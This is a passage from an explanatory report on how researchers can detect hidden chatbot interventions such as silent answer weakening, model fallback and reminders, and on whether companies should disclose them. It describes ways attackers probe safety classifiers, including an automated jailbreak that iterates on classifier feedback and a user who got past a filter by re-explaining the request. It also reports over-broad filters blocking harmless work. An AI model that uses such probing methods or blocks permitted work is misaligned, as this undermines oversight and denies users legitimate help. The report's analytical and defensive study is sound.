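Both of these calculations assume that the investigator knows how well the full model performs. Finding that out is the hardest problem in testing for silent weakening. A success rate of 70 percent could come from a strong model that the company has weakened or from one that was never any better. More trials would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show what the full model could do.

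Fable 5's first users had no unweakened copy to compare against. The API version was weakened too, so comparing against it would show no difference. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. Anthropic itself mentioned the difference secrecy makes in a statement quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

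Outsiders have a few imperfect substitutes for a copy of the model without the safeguard. If a company adds a safeguard to a model that is already public, testers can use earlier results as a baseline, provided someone saved them and the company changed nothing else. A customer with special access might have the unrestricted model but may not be allowed to publish a comparison.

An investigator could also write pairs of problems that require the same skill but differ in subject. One might ask how to divide the training of a language model among 10,000 chips, and the other how to divide a weather simulation among them. If Fable 5 did much worse on the AI problems while an older Claude model did equally well on both, this would suggest weakening. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because the subjects may differ in ways that matter more to one model than to the other. The comparison would also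 miss the weakening if the classifier flagged both problems.

### Faults that look like interventions

Even a well-measured decline in answer quality may be accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Starting on August 5, the first bug sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. A routine change on August 29 increased the share of misdirected requests, which reached 16 percent during the worst hour on August 31. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

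A second bug corrupted the choice of words. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious errors. A third bug sometimes caused the software to overlook the most likely next word. Its effects changed with unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

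Several features of these bugs would have looked like deliberate policy. The misrouting was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. A user's conversation could have suddenly got worse and stayed worse, while a friend with the same subscription noticed nothing. The bugs also overlapped with the first complaints about Claude's long-conversation reminder and with the release of Opus 4.1. Someone who found Claude worse that August had at least three plausible explanations, and more than one could have been true.

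Anthropic's own tests didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about. The company had noticed the rise in complaints but couldn't connect it to a particular change. An outsider with a few dozen chats would have had much less evidence.

Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and that bugs alone caused these problems. Outsiders can't check this directly, but the Thai words that appeared in English answers support it, because no sensible policy would put them there. The denial doesn't cover reducing quality for safety reasons, which Anthropic began doing the following June.

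The best way to distinguish a fault from an intervention is to test a harmless subject at the same time. If Claude gets worse at both AI development and cake recipes, a fault or an update is more likely than a targeted safeguard. If it gets worse only at AI development, a safeguard becomes more plausible, though a fault could also affect long or technical requests more than others. Each trial should start in a new chat because of sticky routing.

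The investigator should also check the company's incident reports, and check them again later. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had published its full explanation by September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Other faults may never be reported. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes server errors that drop earlier messages from a conversation while every automatic check passes. To the novelist, the chatbot would seem to have lost interest in the story.

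Model updates can have even larger effects. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-5's results in the API on the same scenarios in August and October 2025. In August, harmful behaviors were about ten times as common as helpful ones. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, though the model's name in the API was the same. Anyone who tested the API in August and the app in October could have mistaken this update for an effect of the app.

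### Testing many ideas at once

An investigator who tries enough topics will eventually find one where the chatbot seems to behave strangely. If the company has done nothing, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level still have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The same thing happens when thousands of users each run their own small test and post only the surprising results.

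Wang and colleagues ran 63 comparisons, one for each combination of system and test, so without a correction they would have expected about three false alarms. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its place in the list. With 63 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0008 to qualify on its own, while the limit for the tenth smallest is about 0.008. The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to about 5 percent, and 42 of the 63 differences remained significant after it was applied.

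The correction works only if the investigator counts every test, including the ones they abandoned because nothing interesting happened. Someone who has tried 30 subjects informally and can't remember all of them should treat that work as a search for ideas. They can choose the most suspicious subject, write down in advance what result would count as evidence, and test it again with new prompts.

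## How these actions change what a study finds

Most people who study chatbots are studying something other than interventions, such as how well a model writes code, how often it gives voters the wrong deadline, or whether it treats people in distress better than it did last year. An intervention can still change their results without making the data look odd.

### A benchmark score from two models

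Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests models on 89 coding tasks that they carry out by typing commands. Anthropic reports scores of 88.0 percent for Mythos 5, 84.3 percent for Fable 5 and 82.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, so the 3.7-point gap between them comes from Fable 5's filters, chance, or both. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a filter stopped the model partway and Opus 4.8 did the rest.

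Anthropic doesn't give a separate score for those trials, but it is possible to estimate one. Suppose Fable 5 passed the other 79.1 percent of its trials at Mythos 5's average rate. If *x* is the pass rate in the trials that fell back to Opus 4.8, then:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × *x* = 84.3

*x* = (84.3 − 69.6) / 0.209 ≈ 70

Anthropic ran each task five times with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, for 445 trials per model. If it did the same with Fable 5, about 93 trials fell back and about 65 of those succeeded.

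A pass rate of 70 percent is surprisingly low, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent by itself. But the estimate assumes that the trials that fell back were typical, and they probably weren't. Filters react to particular subjects, and tasks that resemble hacking may be harder or easier than the rest. A long trial also gives a filter more text to react to, and long trials are often the difficult ones. The estimate changes a great deal with the difficulty of the affected tasks:

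| Mythos 5's pass rate on the kind of trial that fell back | Its pass rate on the other trials | Implied pass rate after falling back |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 57% |
| 88% | 88% | 70% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% |

In every row, falling back lowers the score by about 18 points, because the overall gap of 3.7 points must come from the 20.9 percent of trials that fell back (3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18). This figure is a better summary than the 70 percent because it doesn't depend on how hard the affected tasks were, but it is still very uncertain. If the trials were independent, the margin of error on the 3.7-point gap would be about 4.5 points, so the true drop could be anything from zero to nearly 40 points. If the drop is real, part of the reason may be that Opus 4.8 had to take over a half-finished job.

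Fable 5's score of 84.3 percent probably understates the ability of the underlying model, and the public product probably won't match Mythos 5's 88.0 percent. The choice of score also affects comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent when run in Codex, which is 4.6 points behind Mythos 5 but only 0.9 behind Fable 5.

On some other benchmarks, the filters hardly affect the score. Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, and Fable 5 scored 80. But ProgramBench requires a model to rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Fable 5's cybersecurity filters block that kind of work, so Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5. Many rows in Anthropic's summary of results have a score for only one of the two versions, so someone who averaged them all to rate "the new Claude" would be combining results for a model with results for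 a filtered product.

A more precise label solves much of this. *Behold Mythos!* attributes a result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8", so readers know that two models may have contributed.

### Misuse tests with the filters on

Tests of a model's behavior have the same problem, which is harder to correct with arithmetic in their case. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looked for behavior such as deceiving users or helping them do harm, mostly tested Mythos 5 without the filters. In its launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is a fair inference about the replies Fable 5 writes, but Opus 4.8 writes some of the replies Fable 5's users receive.

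Anthropic therefore ran a smaller set of tests with the filters on. A version of Opus 4.8 without the usual refusals acted as an investigator and tried to get harmful help from Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Each model ran behind the filters Anthropic used in its products in early June 2026. The investigator could take up to 50 actions per investigation, often over many conversations, and Anthropic ran about 440 investigations per model.

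Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than the other two. But its requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in over half of the conversation transcripts, so the result reflects a combination of models and filters. It is evidence that the released product is harder to misuse, but much weaker evidence that the underlying model is better at resisting misuse, especially since Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its tests without the filters.

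The "over half" figure counts a transcript with one switch in 30 replies the same as one in which Opus 4.8 wrote nearly everything. It also can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter a fallback, because Anthropic chose instructions meant to provoke misuse. An outside researcher who ran similar tests and kept only the text of the replies would wrongly attribute some of Opus 4.8's words to Fable 5 in most of the transcripts.

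### The 2026 election test

Shortly before the US midterm elections, NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Much of the evidence came from *AI Midterms Part 2*, a report that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned from a consulting firm. The report examined 151,872 answers from seven AI products, covering 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

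Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's figures. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

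Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the API doesn't include the standing instructions from Claude's apps. Those instructions couldn't supply the registration deadline for a district in Michigan, which Claude got wrong, but they could tell Claude to search the web or send the user to an official site. Still, the objection only raises a possibility, because Anthropic's reply, as Bot Mutiny summarizes it, includes no error rate for the app.

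The nonprofit's comparison addresses the right question, but it was internal, so readers can't judge how precise it was. If it covered 50 answers each from the API and the website, a website that was wrong 20 percent of the time could easily have seemed comparable to an API that was wrong 33 percent of the time. The one-in-three figure is therefore good evidence about the setup the researchers tested and weaker evidence about what a voter would have seen on Claude's website. Publishing separate error rates for the API and the website, with the number of answers tested on each, would have settled most of the dispute.

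In early 2024, election officials and researchers tested five models on questions about voting. Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the test didn't mirror what people experience with a chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported. The testers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces "don't always provide the same answers" as chatbot websites. But they replied that the models' failures on the test still matter because chatbots and other services rely on those interfaces.

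Products can also change during a test. By October 20, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had begun to use voting information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A test of OpenAI's models through the API could miss this feature. A test of ChatGPT itself could combine answers from before and after the feature was added, so an average for October might describe neither version.

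Sometimes an audit causes a company to change its chatbot. In 2024, AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots on state elections in Germany, reported its findings to the companies, and tested again for an election three weeks later. Only Microsoft's answers had changed. In 2026, Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated the instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If a later test finds fewer errors, that doesn't show that the earlier results were wrong.

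Companies also argue that tests like these don't reflect normal use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations and reports that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of US conversations on Claude's website. That figure is relevant to NPR's finding that chatbots recommended candidates, but it has little bearing on wrong deadlines, because conversations about elections or voting in general were about 50 times as common, at 0.51 percent.

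### Two changes to ChatGPT within days

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, six days after users discovered the safety router. Anyone who compared ChatGPT in August with ChatGPT in mid-October therefore measured the combined effect of the update and the router.

Suppose a researcher selects GPT-4o in August, sends ChatGPT 200 messages from people in distress, and judges 80 of the replies to be poor. When the researcher resends the messages in October, the router passes half of them to the updated GPT-5 model, which gives 10 poor replies. GPT-4o hasn't changed, so it gives 40 poor replies to the other half. The researcher counts 50 poor replies and wrongly reports that GPT-4o has improved by more than a third.

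The improvement can't be divided neatly between the router and the update. If the older GPT-5 model answered poorly 30 percent of the time, the router alone would have reduced the total from 80 to 70. Without the router, the update would have done nothing for this researcher, because GPT-4o would have answered every message. Most of the improvement therefore required both changes.

A researcher with replies sent between September 27 and October 3 could separate the two changes, but that is less than a week of data. Earlier replies are not a safe baseline, since the router may have been running for some time before users noticed it. The best remedy is to sort the replies by the model named in the exported data and compare each model only with itself.

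OpenAI avoided this problem in its published tests by giving the August 15 and October 3 versions of the model the same prompts. The results OpenAI reports vary widely by subject:

| Subject of the test | Acceptable replies, August 15 version | Acceptable replies, October 3 version | Reduction in unacceptable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
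| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |

None of these reductions falls between 65 and 80 percent, the range OpenAI gave for the update as a whole, so it would be a mistake to cite that range as the result of these tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way also favors the newer model, because some of the older model's failures will have been bad luck, and even the same model might do better on a second try.

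Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 improved between August and October. They tested it through the API, where the router presumably played no part, so the improvement is some outside evidence that the update mattered even without the router.

### Weaknesses fixed in the product

Anthropic acknowledges that the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models and had room for improvement on child safety. It says that updates to the system prompt in Claude's apps "largely dealt with" these issues. This may be true of the apps, but readers can learn little from it about the underlying model.

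To test long conversations about self-harm, Anthropic had a Claude model play the user according to a script, then counted the conversations in which the tested model responded appropriately throughout. The results reversed the order of the models:

| Model | API, without a system prompt | Claude's app |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |

Fable 5 would rank last in a study that tested only the API and first in one that tested only the app. The order in the API is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (14 points for Fable 5), but Fable 5's 38-point improvement from the API to the app is much too large to be noise. The system prompt is the most likely cause, because Fable 5's new filters cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, not self-harm.

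According to Anthropic, the new instructions made the model less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm or to give users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned, but were less effective at stopping it from agreeing that self-harm works as a way of coping. An app's instructions also don't always help. In long conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 92 percent of the time in the API and 85 percent in the app.

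Changing the system prompt is a sensible way to fix an urgent problem because the company can do it immediately, while retraining takes much longer. But a developer who builds a companionship app on the API doesn't get the fix automatically, and Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. A company can also rewrite the prompt at any time. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates prompts and filters on a different schedule from models. The 96 percent describes the app in early June 2026, tested with a nearly final version of the prompt. It doesn't show that the model had learned to handle these conversations, or that the app still handled them as well in December.

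### What to record

A study of a chatbot should include enough detail for a reader to tell which product, and which models, produced the results:

- **Surface.** Name the website, phone app or API. For an API, include the full system prompt and any fallback the researchers set up.
- **Date.** Give the day and time of each reply, not just the month of the study.
- **Account.** Record the subscription, the country, and whether memory or custom instructions were on. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes research into such differences, though the researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.
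- **Model named.** Record the model the researcher selected and the model named on each reply. If the product names only the first, write that down too.
- **Notices seen.** Copy the wording of every notice. "No notice seen" is useful only if the researcher explains where they looked.
- **Raw data kept.** Keep the original exports or API responses, including the reasons that answers stopped. Anthropic's API records a server-side fallback in the response, and a researcher who saves only the text will lose it.
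- **Number of repeats.** Give the number of different prompts and the number of tries for each. Count the failed, blocked and discarded trials as well, including chats that the product closed early.

### How strongly to word a claim

The wording should match the evidence. For the novelist's cold reply, it could look like this:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
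| A screenshot of the reply | "The app gave this reply on November 20. The cause is unknown." | "The company has made the chatbot colder." |
| Many replies to the same conversation, more often cold in the app than in the API | "The app answered this conversation coldly more often than the API. Something in the product probably contributed." | "The app adds a hidden reminder." |
| A label on the reply that names a different model | "A model the user didn't choose wrote this reply." | "The sad scene triggered a safety filter." |
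| A replay with 40 cold replies out of 50 with a reminder, and 2 out of 50 without it | "This text can make the model's replies cold." | "This text caused the novelist's cold reply." |
| The same replay, and a record that the product attached that text to the novelist's message | "The reminder probably caused the cold reply." | "Reminders make the chatbot cold toward most users." |

Researchers should be equally specific when they find no effect, because no test can prove that a product doesn't weaken its answers. With 80 trials in each group, a researcher could write: "We would probably have noticed a fall in the success rate from 80 to 60 percent, and we didn't find one. We could easily have missed a smaller one."

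## Deciding whether the user should be told

Investigators need recordings, replays and statistics largely because companies don't tell users when their products have intervened. A company has to decide separately whether to publish its policy, whether to tell users each time it applies the policy, and whether to give them a reason. With the original safeguard in Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic published the policy but planned never to tell anyone when the policy applied.

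### Publishing the policy

The simplest argument for keeping a policy secret is that people look harder for something they know exists. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* wondered why Anthropic had mentioned the safeguard at all, since the weakening would have been hard to detect. Another replied that secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's own researchers, and that a leak would have hurt the company's reputation ten times as much as an admission. The tenfold figure is a guess, but a policy stays secret only if everyone who works on it keeps quiet.

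Publishing a policy without notifying affected users also has a drawback. Once engineers had read that Fable 5 might weaken some answers, they could suspect that any disappointing answer had been weakened. If Anthropic had published nothing, they would have kept trusting the model, and in a few cases that trust would have been misplaced.

The stronger consideration is that outsiders can't object to a policy they don't know about. Critics read about the Fable 5 safeguard, complained, and got it changed within 48 hours. If the safeguard had not been published, it might have run unchanged for months. A company can also describe a policy without explaining how to evade it, for instance by naming the subjects it covers but not the thresholds.

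Where a disclosure is published matters too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the disclosure was on page 13 of the system card. Someone who read only the launch post would have expected a notice every time.

### The case for silence

Anthropic's main argument, in the statement that Willison preserved, was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. If a product shows a notice whenever its filter fires, an attacker with 100 wordings of a forbidden request can find out which ones get through by trying each one once. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* gives the example of boundary-point jailbreaking, an automated attack published by the UK AI Security Institute. The attack repeatedly revises its prompts based on whether Anthropic's classifiers flagged the last attempt, and it can find prompts that defeat those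 classifiers on many different requests.

If the product silently weakens its answers, the attacker has to judge their quality. If the weakening cut the success rate from 80 to 70 percent, even an attacker who knew both figures would need about 150 answers per wording to have an 80 percent chance of recognizing the full model. Testing 100 wordings would take about 15,000 requests, which cost more and are easier for the company to notice.

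Hiding an intervention could also benefit harmless users. A filter that has to withstand probing needs a wide safety margin, so it blocks many innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones. If Anthropic was right that an invisible safeguard could be narrower, produce very few false positives and be ready sooner, hiding it means fewer people are wrongly affected and everyone gets the model earlier.

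A separate argument against telling the user applies to people in distress. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts and then reads that a filter flagged the message may feel judged, stop writing, or learn to avoid the subject. Quietly switching to a model that handles such conversations better could do more good than announcing the switch.

### Testing that case

The argument about probing is strongest for safeguards that have little effect. If the weakening cut the success rate from 80 to 40 percent, an attacker would need only about a dozen answers per wording to recognize it. A company therefore can't easily make the weakening both severe and hard to detect.

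Commenters on the LessWrong post argued about how an attack would work. One suggested sending a few hundred requests that were almost certain to trigger the safeguard, to learn what weakened answers looked like, and then treating any answer that was no better as a refusal. Another objected that if the full model gives brilliant answers only occasionally, the attacker would need so many requests that Anthropic could spot the pattern. But then honest users would also resend their questions to get the best answer, which would make the attacker harder to pick out.

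Companies also have other defenses against probing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company now tells developers about every refusal by a classifier, but it charges for refusals involving biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, even if the model hasn't written anything. Refused requests also count against the developer's rate limits. A rich attacker could afford to pay for each attempt, but the rate limits would still restrict how quickly they could probe.

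*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if silence is more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be more dangerous. One plausible reason is that a weakened answer about a pathogen might still contain something dangerous, while a less capable model may not be able to provide it at all. If so, silent weakening is better suited to slowing a competitor than to preventing a catastrophe.

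Anthropic reasonably warned that visible safeguards might produce more false positives at first. It had already said in its launch post that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. After the change, the visible safeguard sent Opus 4.8 at least one apparently harmless request, which was to check the math in a research paper. By September 2026, however, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories in which it measured few false positives. It hasn't published the rates before and after the change, so the size of any increase is unknown, but the problem seems to have been manageable within about three months.

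The risk that a notice will distress the user is more a reason to word it carefully than to withhold it. Some ChatGPT users, for example, saw a note that named the model that had answered and implied nothing about their state of mind. Secrecy can also backfire, since a vulnerable person who discovers that the model was secretly switched may feel watched as well as judged.

### What silence costs

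People can't report a filter's error if they don't know the filter was triggered. Fable 5's biology filter, which let users see when the product switched models, shows how a visible safeguard can improve. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a new filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

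Anthropic says users' reports help it narrow its safeguards, but in its account of this update it mostly credits rewritten rules, expert advice and retraining. Complaints probably helped, at least by adding pressure. A company could also find many errors by reviewing its own records, so not telling users about interventions would slow corrections but not rule them out.

The harm from a filter's errors depends on whether users know about them, as well as on how many there are. Suppose an invisible filter wrongly flags 10 of every million harmless requests and a visible one wrongly flags 200. The 200 people who get a notice can reword the request, try another model or complain, while the 10 who don't may spend a week building on a bad answer.

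Another objection is that a company could quietly extend a hidden safeguard to new subjects. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this during the few days the Fable 5 safeguard was in use. But the examples in its description have since changed and now include developing kernels (small programs that run on AI chips) for certain nonstandard chips, which Anthropic didn't mention in June. This may be a clarification or an extension. Because the safeguard is visible, engineers who work on kernels can find out whether it affects them.

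The loss of trust affected far more people than the safeguard did. Anthropic expected to weaken answers in only 0.03 percent of traffic, but the LessWrong writer's friends were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 for any of their research. A reliable notice also helps users in the other 99.97 percent, because when they don't see one, they know their answer wasn't weakened. Without notices, outsiders also have trouble checking a company's test results, because the company can blame the safeguard if they get a lower score than it reported.

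This uncertainty is especially harmful to AI safety researchers. Much of their work involves training models or studying their internals, which is close to the work Anthropic wanted to restrict. A hidden safeguard could introduce an error into an experiment, and the researcher might mistake that error for a finding. A visible fallback lets researchers discard or repeat the affected work, though they still don't get Fable 5's help.

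Some critics objected mainly to who was making the decision. According to Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would increase the imbalance of power. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors. Notifying users doesn't answer this objection, because the same few people still decide what everyone else may use, but it does let affected users find each other and challenge the decision.

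### Giving a reason

A company could tell the user only that a different model answered, or it could also explain why. An explanation helps an attacker somewhat, but most attackers already know what is dangerous about their request. The larger risk is hurting people with a reason that is wrong or too personal. For example, "We noticed signs of psychosis" would be a terrible message to send to a novelist writing in a character's voice.

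For most other subjects, giving the user a broad reason is useful. If a filter reacted to the novelist's attached toxicology article, the word "biology" would point to the article, and they could remove it. Without a reason, they might keep rewriting a harmless message.

Two comments on the LessWrong post illustrate this. One person asked how scores on a psychological test looked after controlling for IQ, and could only guess that the filter had treated the question as biology. Another asked about debugging and was told the problem was cybersecurity. The second person opened a new chat and explained what had happened, and Fable 5 apologized and helped. This let an honest user get around a mistake, but a dishonest user could try the same explanation.

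When Anthropic's API refuses a request, it gives one of five policy areas (`cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` or `general_harms`) and usually a short explanation, but it doesn't identify the words that triggered the filter. If the refusal fits none of these areas, both the category and the explanation are empty. Anthropic describes this as normal, so developers won't always get a reason.

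### Reminders, retractions and endings

The argument about probing hardly applies to a reminder triggered by the length of a chat, because an attacker can already count messages. The main drawback of a notice would be clutter. Anthropic could avoid most of it by publishing the reminder's wording once and putting a small mark on each message that includes it. Publication would make reminders easier to forge, but users have circulated a version of the text since 2025. Publication would also let researchers test the real wording.

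A reminder triggered by a classifier is harder to disclose. Attackers would learn from a notice that the filter had fired, and an innocent person could learn that they were under suspicion. A record in the exported data would be a reasonable compromise, because investigators could find it but users wouldn't see it in the middle of a painful conversation.

Retracting an answer without a notice protects almost nothing, because an attacker who watches the answer disappear already knows that a filter fired. It mostly confuses users who looked away. A permanent line stating that the product had removed an answer would keep them from mistaking the deletion for a refusal. Anthropic's API already does something similar by reporting the refusal and its category, even when a filter stops an answer partway.

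Telling users why a conversation ended does little harm, because knowing how many insults Claude tolerates isn't dangerous. The warning Claude is supposed to give beforehand is more useful than a notice afterward, because users can still change their behavior.

Silent weakening is the only intervention that would fail if users were told about it, because they would take the question to another model. A company that wants to be open about the restriction might as well refuse the request or reroute it, as Anthropic eventually did.

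### Partial disclosure

Between complete silence and a full explanation, a company has several options:

| Option | What an honest user gains | What an attacker gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices for some categories | Prompt warning on those subjects | Immediate feedback on those subjects | Users still have to wonder about the other categories |
| Delayed notice | A chance to recheck old answers | Feedback, but slowly | The user may already have relied on the answer |
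| Reason codes in the API | A record of the policy area | Immediate feedback, sometimes at a price | People using the app don't see the codes |
| Access for auditors | Independent figures on scope and errors | Very little | Nobody learns about their own chat |
| An appeal | A way to correct mistakes | Very little, if a person reviews it | It is useless to people who don't know they were flagged |

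The launch version of Fable 5 had notices for some categories, and the backlash was about the category without them. Notices also have to cover every reply that follows a switch. In Claude's apps, the model menu stays on Opus after a fallback, so the user can see which model is answering. In the API, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those replies lack the marker that shows a switch, so a developer has to check the model's name on each one. App users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides what to do next.

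A delayed notice would address probing most directly. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, each depending on the result of the last. At one minute per step, it takes less than two hours. If the product waited a day before disclosing each result, the attack would take more than three months, though attackers could shorten this by testing many wordings at once. The delay would be acceptable for the novelist writing a sad scene, but not for an engineer about to start an expensive training run.

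Nobody outside Anthropic could check some of the claims about Fable 5, including the 0.03 percent estimate and the promise of very few false positives. Auditors could check them if they had a sample of flagged requests and access to the model without the safeguard. An audit could show whether the company was keeping to its stated scope, but a particular user still wouldn't know whether a filter had weakened a given answer.

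Appeals vary in how much they cover. The form in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* is for people whose accounts the company has suspended or terminated. Claude users can send feedback about a single blocked request. OpenAI similarly asked Codex users to report mistaken rerouting. Users who verify their identity avoid the problem in future requests but give up some privacy. One user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* complained that false triggers were locking people out until they verified.

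### How people respond to notices

A notice helps only if people see and understand it. In the experiments by Tang et al. and Salvi et al., many people missed or misjudged a chatbot's advertising even when it was labeled. A notice that the model has changed may be easier to understand.

Users' reactions to Fable 5's notices were mixed. The person who asked about debugging found the rejection "very jarring" and somewhat offensive, which surprised them. The one who asked about IQ couldn't take offense because the filters were obviously oversensitive. These comments come from a forum for people interested in AI, so they are a poor guide to how someone in distress would react.

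### What the law requires

The main laws that apply to chatbots in the EU and California impose no general duty to tell users that a product added a reminder, switched models or weakened an answer. Some cover related situations, and rules against deception could apply to particular cases.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a disclosure found only in the terms and conditions isn't enough. They also warn that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people stop noticing them. But someone whose message goes from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is still talking to an AI, so this duty doesn't cover the switch. Article 5 bans deceptive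 techniques that significantly impair people's ability to make informed decisions, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and most rerouting would fall well short of that.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closer. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users reasons for removing or restricting content the users provided. A chatbot's answer isn't provided by the user, so the article probably doesn't cover retractions. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unsettled how far the designation covers ChatGPT's ordinary chat function. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers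 access to data. If the chat function is covered, researchers might be able to request data on safety routing, but users still wouldn't get a notice in their own chats.

Consumer law is the most promising route for someone who was misled. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, including omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly covers misleading statements and omissions. A subscriber would have a plausible complaint if they paid for GPT-4o, selected it, and got a different model while the menu still showed GPT-4o. A court might still decide that OpenAI's terms allowed the switch or that it made too little difference. Fable 5's launch post might also have misled customers by leaving out the hidden safeguard. But the EU directive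 protects only consumers, and the engineers affected by the safeguard were mostly using Claude for work.

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. That would probably include one kind of hidden insertion, a safety summary that ChatGPT had stored about a user's earlier conversations, but the user has to ask for it.

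California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which may or may not include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. For users they know to be minors, they must repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation and suggest a break. They must also publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law therefore requires a visible message when the case for sparing the user a notice is strongest, but it doesn't require the operator to disclose that a different model has taken over the conversation.
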